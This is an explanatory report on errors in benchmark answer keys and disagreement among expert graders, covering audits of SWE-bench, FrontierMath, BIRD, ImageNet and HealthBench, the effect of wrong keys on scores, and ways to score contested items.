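Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug report in a software project. The model receives the report and the code, and its repair has to pass hidden tests taken from the change that the project's developers made. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks in 2024, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its audit of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

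In 49 of these, the tests were too strict. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. One report describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the developers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three. The other seven had different problems.

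By these engineers' standards, the 82 tasks put the benchmark's error rate at 16.4% or higher. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least some repairs, but the audit did not check whether they also accept bad ones.

The audit also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require the parameter "edit_only", which the task doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning used information about it from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

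OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task, and 249 were judged broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of the public tasks, and OpenAI puts the true share at about 30%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the share could be higher.

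Models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete work can pass. For about 69 tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. The model may have guessed the unstated requirements or seen the solutions in training, or the engineers may have been too harsh.

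OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones other developers use. But it published worked examples from SWE-bench Verified with the code, so readers can check them.

### Corrections to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Most of the problems are secret, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow.

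The corrected version Epoch released in June fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). This is more than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, so later work evidently found further errors. Because the review covered the whole benchmark, the 42% is closer to a true error rate than OpenAI's 59.4%. Outsiders can't check corrections to the secret problems, though, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of them.

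In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch described the errors as small but critical. All scores were higher on the corrected version, but the models' ranking was similar.

### Corrections that reordered a leaderboard

Correction changed the ranking much more on BIRD, a benchmark for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. Each item has a human-written reference query, and a system passes if its query returns the same result. One question asks which schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query counts "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten.

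Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, drew 100 items at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set. An AI agent tested each reference query against the database and reported suspected errors. The researchers then corrected 48 items, mostly by changing the query but sometimes also the question, the accompanying hint or the data. They ran 16 open-source systems on the old and new versions. Twelve scored higher after the correction and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to 31%. These were some of the largest changes in rank:

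| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. In five of the items it gained, the reference query had wrongly counted duplicates. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by 3%, because most competing systems gained more.

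With only 100 items in the sample, chance could account for some of the changes. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample, so correction changed the ranking much more than sampling did. The changes for individual systems are less certain. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52% because nine verdicts changed in its favour and 13 against it. The standard error of that change is about 4.7 points, so correction might not have lowered its score on another 100 items.

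The corrections may also be biased. Jin and colleagues revised each item up to three times to reach agreement with their checking agent, which they built on o3. When a question is ambiguous, this could favour systems that interpret it as o3 does.

A second team audited the same development set for *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) and found errors in 68 of 200 randomly sampled items, or 34%. Two doctoral students reviewed the items independently, and two professors settled their disagreements. BIRD's own team had released a corrected version in November 2025, after a review by five doctoral students and industry engineers, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

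The two teams' error rates differ by 14 points, which is about 2.3 standard errors for samples of 100 and 200. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, so the teams probably applied different standards. Slight differences between their copies of the benchmark may also have contributed. Other audits that Zhou and colleagues cite put BIRD's error rate anywhere from 7% to over 50%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the auditors defined an error, and especially whether they counted ambiguous questions.

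### How wrong keys change a score

Suppose a share *e* of the keys is wrong, and the model's true accuracy is *a*. On a sound item, the model gets credit when it is right. Sound items therefore contribute *a*(1 − *e*) to its score. On an item with a wrong key, a right answer gets no credit, and a wrong answer gets credit only if it matches the key. If a wrong answer matches with probability *m*, these items contribute *e*(1 − *a*)*m*. The total is:

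observed score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*)*m*

The formula assumes that the model is as likely to be right on items with wrong keys as on the others. It covers keys that reject the right answer, but not tests that check too little. Those tests accept the right answer along with some wrong ones, so they can only raise scores.

A perfect model has *a* = 1, so its observed score is 1 − *e*. The second term adds little to the scores of other strong models. With 5% wrong keys, 95% accuracy and a one-in-three chance of a match, it adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Scores therefore level off near 1 − *e*, and developers may mistake this ceiling for a limit of the models. In FrontierMath's hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If each of those errors had made the key wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version. When Epoch released the corrected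 tier, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it.

If independence holds and *m* is the same for all models, wrong keys don't change the ranking. An extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − *e* − *em* points to the observed score, which is positive at any plausible error rate. With *e* at 5% and *m* at one in three, as before, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to about 1.9.

Suppose 5% of the answer keys in a 2,000-item benchmark are wrong. Model A is right on 97% of the items with correct keys and never matches a wrong key. Model B is right on 95% of the items with correct keys but matches 80% of the wrong keys.

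| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on the 1,900 sound items | 1,843 | 1,805 |
| Credit on the 100 items with wrong keys | 0 | 80 |
| Observed score | 92.2% | 94.3% |

Model A is better, but model B scores about 2 points higher. B needs to match only 39 of the 100 wrong keys to overtake A. B might match that many because its training data included the keys, or because it repeats a misconception held by the people who wrote them.

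Some real models match wrong keys. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit on two BIRD items after the correction because it had counted duplicates, as the reference queries had. GPT-5.2 met a requirement it apparently remembered from training. The clearest case is in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, where Land and Bikel (2026) studied reward models, which score other models' answers, on benchmarks that ask which answer is better. On items with apparently wrong keys, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, that difference alone would raise the model's score by 2 points relative to its peers. Land and Bikel can't tell whether the model had trained on the benchmark's data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

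ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled photographs, may show the same effect on a larger scale. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled its 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the old labels were wrong. With the new labels, conventionally trained image classifiers gained at most 1.2% in accuracy, while general-purpose multimodal models gained 5–6%. This is probably because the classifiers had learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, including some of the mistakes. The annotators also saw suggestions from AI models while they worked, which may have moved the new labels towards those models' answers.

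The formula may also explain why FrontierMath's ranking hardly changed. Its answers are often specific numbers, and a model is unlikely to give the same wrong number as the key, so *m* is close to zero for every model. In database queries, leaving out the instruction to remove duplicates is a natural mistake for both people and models, and systems differ in how often they make it.

### Finding the suspect items

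Reviewing every item takes a lot of work, so auditors usually use models' answers to select which items to check. If several strong models independently give the same answer and it contradicts the key, the key may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will give the same wrong answer at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%, of the time.

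When all four models agree on an answer that contradicts the key, the chance that the key is wrong depends on how many keys are wrong to begin with. If each model is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be right on 0.65⁴, or 17.9%, of items. If 34% of the keys are wrong, unanimous right answers will contradict a wrong key on 6.1% of items, and unanimous wrong answers will contradict a right key on at most 1.0%. At least 86% of the unanimous contradictions are then errors in the key. If only 2% of the keys are wrong, that share could be as low as 20%.

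The models' errors aren't independent either, since they learn from much of the same text. The SALUS software tries to allow for this by using models from different companies and learning which to trust on each kind of query. On the random sample of 200, it found 62 of the 68 errors and wrongly flagged 15 sound items. A simple majority vote of the four models found 60 errors but wrongly flagged 25 sound items. SALUS does less well when the same problem misleads all the models. On a larger set of reviewed items, it missed three of the seven errors that came from inconsistent data, because every model queried the same faulty tables.

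Land and Bikel fit a difficulty model to the answers of 114 AI models on about 19,000 items. Stronger models should match the key more often on a sound item and less often on one with a wrong key. For each item, Land and Bikel fit one curve on which the strongest models always match the key and another on which those models never do, and they flag the item if the second curve fits better.

GPT-5.4, combining the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 items with the strongest signal had wrong keys. A mistake common to strong models could therefore have caused an item to be both flagged and confirmed as wrong. The researchers also treated all the keys in GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test, as correct, because those items are hard to judge without expertise. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, was 91.5% precise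 on its top 200 items. Evaluators who already have item-level results can start with this method.

Experts then have to decide which flags are right. In an earlier study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators reconsidered difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer in about half the cases. Adopting every suggestion would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

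Experts should ideally work blind. A reviewer who first reads an AI's explanation of why the key is wrong may be too easily persuaded, and one who sees the key first may defend it. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro formed their own judgement before reading the AI's analysis, but they had already seen the reference solution. Under a stricter procedure, experts would answer the question themselves, or choose between the key's answer and the models' answer without knowing which is which. Experts should also work independently, because a confident colleague can influence the others.

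### Why auditing only failures misleads

OpenAI's first audit examined tasks that a model had failed, which is an efficient way to find overly strict tests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how unrepresentative failed items can be. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and compared their answers with the new labels. The old labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, but for 61% of the 1,892 images that every classifier got wrong. An auditor who looked only at those 1,892 images and applied the result to the whole set would overestimate the error rate more than fivefold.

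Auditing only failures also biases the corrected scores upward. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 items. Reviewers examine the 200 failures, find that the model was right in 80 of them, and raise its score from 80% to 88%. They don't check the 800 passes, some of which may be undeserved because the model matched a wrong key or satisfied a test that checked too little. Correcting only one model's failures also favours it over other models, which may have failed different faulty items.

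The remedy is for reviewers to examine a random control sample in the same way as the suspect items. If they check 100 randomly chosen passes and find that three were undeserved, about 24 of the 800 passes are probably undeserved, and the score is about 85.6% instead of 88%. The corrected score is uncertain because the sample is small, but it is less misleading than 88%. The 95% interval for the share of undeserved passes is 0.6% to 8.5%, which corresponds to a corrected score between 81.2% and 87.5%.

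Reviewers who know that every item is suspect may find faults too readily, so it also helps to mix in control items without labeling them as controls. Auditors can then measure how often reviewers find fault with ordinary items.

Evaluators can estimate the overall error rate by auditing a random sample, as both text-to-SQL teams did. A sample of 200 items with 68 errors gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 41%. This is precise enough to show that BIRD has a serious problem, but the audit identifies only the errors in the sample. Auditors who want to repair a benchmark also need the models' flags.

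### Correcting a key without losing the record

Once reviewers confirm an error, evaluators only need to rescore the stored outputs if the fault was in the key or the grader. If the question was wrong, they have to rerun the models on the corrected version. Epoch did both in January 2026 after finding faults in two problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. According to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch regraded the old answers. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch reran that problem, but only for models that had scored over 10%. This saved money but was slightly unfair to weaker models, since any that could have solved the corrected problem missed out on about 2 points on the 48-problem private set.

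Epoch raised the benchmark's version number from 1.1.3 to 1.1.4 to reflect the fixes, and it kept version 1 available after releasing version 2. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the key. If a developer reports 80% for an old model with the old key and 88% for a new model with a corrected one, the new model may be no better. Guo therefore recommends reporting the corrected score next to the original. The original can be compared with earlier published scores, and the difference between the two shows the effect of the correction. That difference may be small. On half of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because models fail on them, new labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

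*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of the whole process. In its benchmark, models identify which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. A panel of AI models flagged suspicious items, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently. A rule fixed in advance required two of the three to agree, which prevented the researchers from choosing corrections that favoured one of the models they were comparing. The researchers changed 211 labels, removed 56 items that had no answer, and published each reviewer's choices and reasons. They then scored the same stored predictions with each version of the key, to distinguish gains due to better labels from gains due to better models.

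One round of correction is rarely enough. For example, 47 errors remained after BIRD's official review. Volkov and colleagues expected to write their guidelines once and then label the images, but new problems kept appearing. At first they asked annotators to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that people notice immediately, and later began a second pass over images it had already labelled.

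### Items that review may not settle

Auditors assume that careful review can establish the right answer. This is reasonable for an SQL query that counts kindergarten pupils by mistake, but not for every item. In Zhou and colleagues' full set of 298 reviewed items, the two students agreed on 86%, and the professors then decided the rest. Every item therefore received a definite label, including any that equally competent people might have decided differently.

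The lexicographers disagreed more, with an agreement score of only 0.54 on the hard items, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A two-of-three vote can still produce an answer key for these items, but the dissenting expert may have good reasons. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related dictionary senses into broader ones, the experts agreed more often, which suggests that some of the original questions had no single right answer.

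## Studies of experts who disagree about the right answer

Studies in which several experts judge the same items, as the lexicographers did, are good evidence of how often experts disagree but weaker evidence of why, because most record only the verdicts. Evaluators need to know the cause of a disagreement because the right response depends on it.

### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking a medicine before an operation, and a model says yes. Three doctors call the answer right and two call it wrong. This could have at least four causes:

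- *Carelessness*: a doctor misread the name of the medicine.
- *An underspecified question*: the patient didn't name the operation, so some doctors imagined a minor one and others a major one.
- *Unsettled facts*: nobody has run a good trial comparing patients who stop with patients who continue.
- *Differing values or professional judgement*: the doctors agree on the risks, but some worry more about bleeding and others about blood clots.

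A second look usually removes careless mistakes. It can also reveal that a question is underspecified and needs rewriting. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which leave out context, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". The patient's question is ambiguous, and naming the operation would fix it. Fixing a vague question requires defining the concept, and experts may disagree about the definition.

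More review can't settle a medical question that nobody has studied. The doctors can only agree that the answer is unknown, and a model that says so should get credit. Disagreements that come from different values can remain however much review and research is done.

Evaluators can learn something about why experts disagree by asking each one what further information would change their verdict. If a doctor replies "the type of operation", the question left out information that affects the doctor's verdict.

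### Physicians grading the same replies

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores models' replies in medical conversations. According to The Decoder, it uses 48,000 rubric criteria. To check the grading, physicians judged whether replies met 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of these judgments on 29,511 replies, or about two per reply.

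*JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728 on 52 of HealthBench's cases. The measure weights the verdicts "met" and "not met" equally and would be 1 if the physicians always agreed. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's automatic grader, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other, but that level of agreement is a modest standard.

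*JHealthBench-L* adapts HealthBench for Japan and includes new verdicts from two physicians per case, who judged whether a reply from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 met each criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 items. Chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures the improvement over chance as a share of the maximum possible, was therefore (75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.51.

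Wording seems to affect agreement. The two physicians saw different versions of the text for another 66 items, and they agreed on only 38 of these (58%), judging by the published percentages. The sample is small, and the organisers may have changed those texts because the originals were unclear.

Disagreements over individual criteria can add up to large differences in scores. The two physicians' scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. If such differences were random, they would mostly cancel out over 500 cases, leaving a typical gap of about 1.3 percentage points between two physicians' averages. But a physician who is consistently stricter would give a lower average no matter how many cases there were.

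These figures show only how well physicians agree that a reply meets a criterion already written. They might agree less about which criteria to write. HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' own queries, has 525 cases, and *InclusionMed* (2026) says that physicians developed the rubrics for each case. *Provider Education* (2026), a slide presentation, says that at least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review. Users therefore see one rubric per case, whether the physicians agreed readily or one gave way.

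### Professionals comparing finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured agreement among experts in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their work and supplied solutions. Other members of the same occupation then compared a model's work with the expert's, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average.

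The researchers recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

Much of this agreement could arise by chance, especially for weak models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons (0.125² + 0.875²). For a model that wins half of its comparisons, chance agreement would be 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed less about stronger models, which are the ones developers are most likely to be deciding about.

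Unclear tasks explain only a little of the disagreement. Experts rated about 8% of the 220 public tasks as underspecified. Even if graders agreed on those tasks only half the time, the tasks would account for about 4 of the 29 percentage points of disagreement. Professional taste probably explains more, because graders also considered style, format and relevance. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a panel that cared more about appearance would tend to favour Claude.

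Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-rate some of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. The exercise left out GPT-5's wins, so it doesn't show that the original graders were too harsh.

### The same expert three months later

Experts also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals based on patents. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. About three months later, Lin and colleagues asked them to score some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same; 37.5% rose and 25% fell, all by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores this covers. The percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so the true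 rate may be quite different.

In the main experiment, the researchers tried to get a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict each expert's scores. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the score exactly. With no examples of the expert's scoring, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2%. Further training on the second expert's scores raised the 2% to 29%.

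This is only indirect evidence of how much the experts differ. An expert who always scores one point higher than the model would never match it, even if both ranked the proposals in the same order. Accuracy also varied between the six qualities the experts scored, averaging 33–36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4% on any scale with fewer than 25 points, so the model was probably scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low.

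Lin and colleagues think accuracy was higher for some qualities because experts can judge them from the proposal's text. This explanation is doubtful for market size, which they elsewhere list among the qualities that often require outside knowledge and personal judgement.

Each expert explained in writing how they assigned scores, and the researchers used a method that edits a model's weights to add these criteria to the expert's background. This lowered accuracy for seven experts, raised it for one and made no difference for one. A larger model might have used the criteria better. The experts also wrote the criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. If so, a more detailed rubric may not end their disagreements.

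### Raters who accept more than one answer

Some disagreement arises because the rating form makes people choose a single answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied items for which a rater could reasonably accept more than one answer, which they call rating indeterminacy. A forced-choice form requires each rater to pick one answer, while a response-set form has them mark every answer they consider acceptable.

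Suppose ten people judge whether a reply is toxic, and four choose "toxic" while six choose "not toxic". If none of the six would also accept "toxic", 40% of the raters consider that label acceptable. If three of the six would, the figure is 70%. In general, if a share β of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", then

share who accept "toxic" = 0.4 + 0.6β

The votes contain no information about β, so they are compatible with any figure from 40% to 100%, and collecting more forced-choice votes doesn't help. Guerdan and colleagues prove that evaluators can recover the missing information only if the rating form includes instructions for cases where several answers seem reasonable, such as choosing a "maybe" option.

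This can change which LLM judge looks best. Suppose β is 0.5 for the human raters, so 70% of them accept "toxic". Judge X chooses "toxic" 40% of the time and never accepts both answers. Judge Y chooses "toxic" 20% of the time but would also accept it in 60% of the cases where it chooses "not toxic", so it accepts "toxic" 68% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). On the forced-choice form, X matches the raters' 40% exactly and Y is off by 20 points. On the response-set form, Y is off by 2 points and X by 30. Y is the better choice for a company that wants to remove every reply that at least half of people would accept as toxic.

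Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or consistent with its source. They ran each LLM ten times per item to estimate how it would answer in both forced-choice and response-set form. They then selected the best judge by various measures of agreement with human raters and checked how well it could decide which outputs to filter out and estimate the share of outputs with a given property. Judges selected with forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

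The LLMs differed widely in how they handled uncertain items, with β ranging from about 0.1 to 0.53 on fluency. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure for that task, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have increased the error by 28 percentage points.

The study's main weakness is that its human ratings came only from forced-choice forms, so the researchers had to assume values of β for people. They based these values on the range they found for LLMs and used the same value for every item in a task. The 31% is therefore a better guide to how badly the usual method can fail than to how badly it typically does. When β was below about 0.2 to 0.3, one measure that compares the full distribution of votes did nearly as well as response sets. Collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only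 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for everything, so evaluators can check whether they have this problem without collecting response sets for every item.

### Ways to score contested items

After reviewing and rewriting what they can, evaluators still have to score the items on which experts disagree. They have at least six options:

| Method | Best case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
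| Majority vote | There is a right answer, and the experts make mistakes independently | A 3–2 vote counts as much as a 5–0 vote |
| Adjudication by another expert | Somebody overlooked a fact that the adjudicator can check | One person decides a question that may divide the profession |
| Dropping contested items | The claim is only about settled knowledge | The score leaves out many of the hardest cases |
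| Accepting any expert's answer | Several answers really are acceptable | One careless expert can make a wrong answer count |
| Credit by share of experts | The panel is large and represents the profession | Popularity counts as correctness, and no model can get full marks |
| Separate results for each group of experts | The groups follow different professional standards | Each group's reference comes from fewer people, and there is no single score |

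Another approach is to grade the reasoning instead of the conclusion. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses an LLM to draft rubrics and instructs it to write criteria that grade the reasoning whenever a clinical claim is debatable. This suits unsettled facts because two careful doctors can weigh the same evidence and reach different conclusions. However, it may give credit to a plausible argument for bad advice.

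The choice of method can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose five experts answer 100 questions, each with two possible answers. They agree unanimously on 60 and split 3–2 on the other 40. Model A matches the experts on 54 of the unanimous questions and the majority on 20 of the split ones. Model B matches them on 50 unanimous questions and 28 split ones. Chance could explain the gaps between the models on only 100 questions, so this example assumes that the same proportions hold in a much larger test.

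| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74 | 78 |
| Credit by share of experts | 74 | 71.6 |
| Accepting any expert's answer | 94 | 90 |
| Unanimous items only | 90% | 83% |

With credit by share, the majority's answer to a contested item earns 0.6 and the minority's earns 0.4. A therefore gets 54 + 20 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 74, and B gets 50 + 28 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.4 = 71.6. The highest possible score is 84.

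Which model is better depends on *q*, the share of disputed questions on which the majority is right. If the unanimous answers are correct and neither model is better than the other at identifying when the majority is wrong, A's expected number of correct answers is 54 + 20*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 74, whatever *q* is. B's is 50 + 28*q* + 12(1 − *q*) = 62 + 16*q*, so B is ahead only if *q* is above 75%. Under the same assumptions, adjudication puts B ahead only if the adjudicator upholds the majority in more than 30 of the 40 disputes.

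If both answers are equally plausible before the vote and each expert is independently right with probability *p*, the majority in a 3–2 vote is no more likely to be right than a single expert. The chance of the observed vote is proportional to *p*³(1 − *p*)² if the majority is right and to *p*²(1 − *p*)³ if the minority is right, and dividing the first by their sum gives *p*. B's lead is therefore justified only if a typical expert is right more than 75% of the time on these items, which may be the ones experts find hardest.

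If the experts differ over values, there may be no right answer for the majority to find. Suppose the same three hospital specialists always form the majority and the same two family doctors always form the minority. B leads 78 to 74 by the specialists' standards, but A leads 74 to 62 by the family doctors'. Evaluators should then report both results.

Evaluators should also find out whether experts who disagree would accept each other's answers. On a forced-choice form, five experts can split 3–2 whether they would all accept either answer or consider the other side's answer dangerous. Accepting any expert's answer is sensible in the first case but reckless in the second. A response-set form, on which experts mark every answer they would accept, would distinguish the two cases.

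### When a dispute should block a conclusion

Evaluators should not announce a ranking that changes from one defensible scoring rule to another. In the example, they can say that A is better on settled questions, but not which model is better on the whole test unless they have a good reason to trust or distrust the 3–2 majorities.

The same applies to thresholds. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 75 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. B scores above the threshold by majority vote but below it with credit by share, so the developer should resolve more of the contested items or apply the safeguards as a precaution. If the threshold were 60, B would be above it on every calculation in the example, including its 62 by the family doctors' standards, and the developer could apply the safeguards without resolving the dispute.

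Few conclusions would hold under every rule for handling expert disagreement, and not every rule is defensible. Counting any expert's answer as correct is hard to defend if one of the experts was careless, as is dropping contested items if the claim covers difficult cases. As with thresholds, evaluators should decide which rules are acceptable before they see the scores.

### Models that may know better than their referees

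All the methods in the table take their answers from the experts, so they fail when every expert is wrong. This is becoming a practical concern as models improve. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, two of its 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored physicians' own replies on HealthBench. In tests from September 2024, doctors could still improve older models' replies by editing them, while the replies they wrote unaided scored lowest.

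These results show that the models' replies met more of the rubric criteria, but not that the replies contained anything the physicians didn't know. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, which is presumably one reason HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length. A rubric also can't give credit for a correct point that its author didn't know about.

GDPval's comparisons have no such ceiling, because a grader can prefer the model's work to the expert's. But the grader has to recognise that the model's work is better, and a grader who shares a mistaken belief with the rest of the profession will mark down a model that contradicts it.

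The best evidence that a model is right and the experts are wrong comes from a check that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions, such as a formal proof, a measurement or a later outcome. For example, a model and a panel of doctors could both record their diagnoses before the biopsy results arrive. Suppose the biopsies show that only one side was right in 40 cases, and that the model was right in 28 of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

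When no outcome is available, evaluators can test whether the experts change their minds after reading the model's reasons. Since a fluent argument can persuade people of something false, the experts should read equally polished arguments for both answers without knowing which one the model chose. The test should also include items with known answers, to measure how often the experts accept a well-written argument for a wrong answer. If they usually reject such arguments but move towards the model's answer on the disputed items, the model may well be right. Agreement from more specialised experts who haven't seen the model's answer would strengthen the case.

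### Who sits on the panel

How much disagreement a study finds depends partly on the size of its panel. Suppose a fifth of a profession would reject an answer that the rest accept. Two randomly chosen members would agree 68% of the time. A panel of five would be unanimous 33% of the time, and a panel of 20 only about 1% of the time. A larger panel would therefore disagree on many items that a small panel judged unanimously.

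The choice of experts and cases also matters. GDPval had at least five qualified professionals per occupation, but its organisers accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. They then promoted contributors whose tasks they judged consistently good to the role of reviewer. Professionals with a different idea of good work probably had less influence on the references. HealthBench Professional includes only 525 of 15,079 candidate examples and, according to *Provider Education*, deliberately over-represents difficult ones by a factor of about 3.5. Physicians may disagree more about these cases than about everyday questions.

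*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two larger groups: 90 physicians, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training), and 45 physicians who were more senior. Across 82,500 matched verdicts, agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven. Since the groups differed in seniority, their disagreements may reflect experience as well as individual opinion. A developer who could afford to hire only the residents would not know which of their verdicts the senior physicians would have reversed.

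## Experiments on automatic graders

Few evaluators can afford to pay a panel of physicians to grade every answer, so most suites use software. Researchers test this software by running it on answers that people have already graded and counting its mistakes. The results are good evidence of how often the software misgrades those answers, but weaker evidence of how often it will misgrade another model's answers, because different models make different kinds of mistakes.

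### What each grader gets wrong

| Grader | Accepts wrongly | Rejects wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | A reply with the right words in the wrong sense, such as "It was not Paris" | A right answer in other words, such as "atomic bomb" where the key has "nuclear weapon" |
| Executable tests | A program that fails only on inputs the tests never try | A correct program that lacks a detail the task never mentioned |
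| LLM judge | A fluent answer with a mistake the judge doesn't recognise | A right answer that conflicts with what the judge learned in training |

If the key is "Paris", strict matching, which requires the whole reply to equal the key, would reject both "It was not Paris" and "The answer is Paris". Evaluators therefore often pass any reply that contains the keyed answer. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) tested this lenient matching on factual questions, along with BERTScore and five LLM judges that received the key. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of a reply with that of the key, and passes the reply if the two are similar enough. The paper compared each grader's results with the majority verdict of three graduate students. Matching badly underestimated the models' accuracy. BERTScore usually overestimated it, presumably because a wrong city is quite similar in meaning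 to the right one.

An automatic grader can give higher average scores but grade individual answers less accurately. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 42.3% with exact matching and 63.0% with BERTScore. Yet exact matching agreed more closely with the graduate students' judgments of individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.28, because the answers it passed were usually right.

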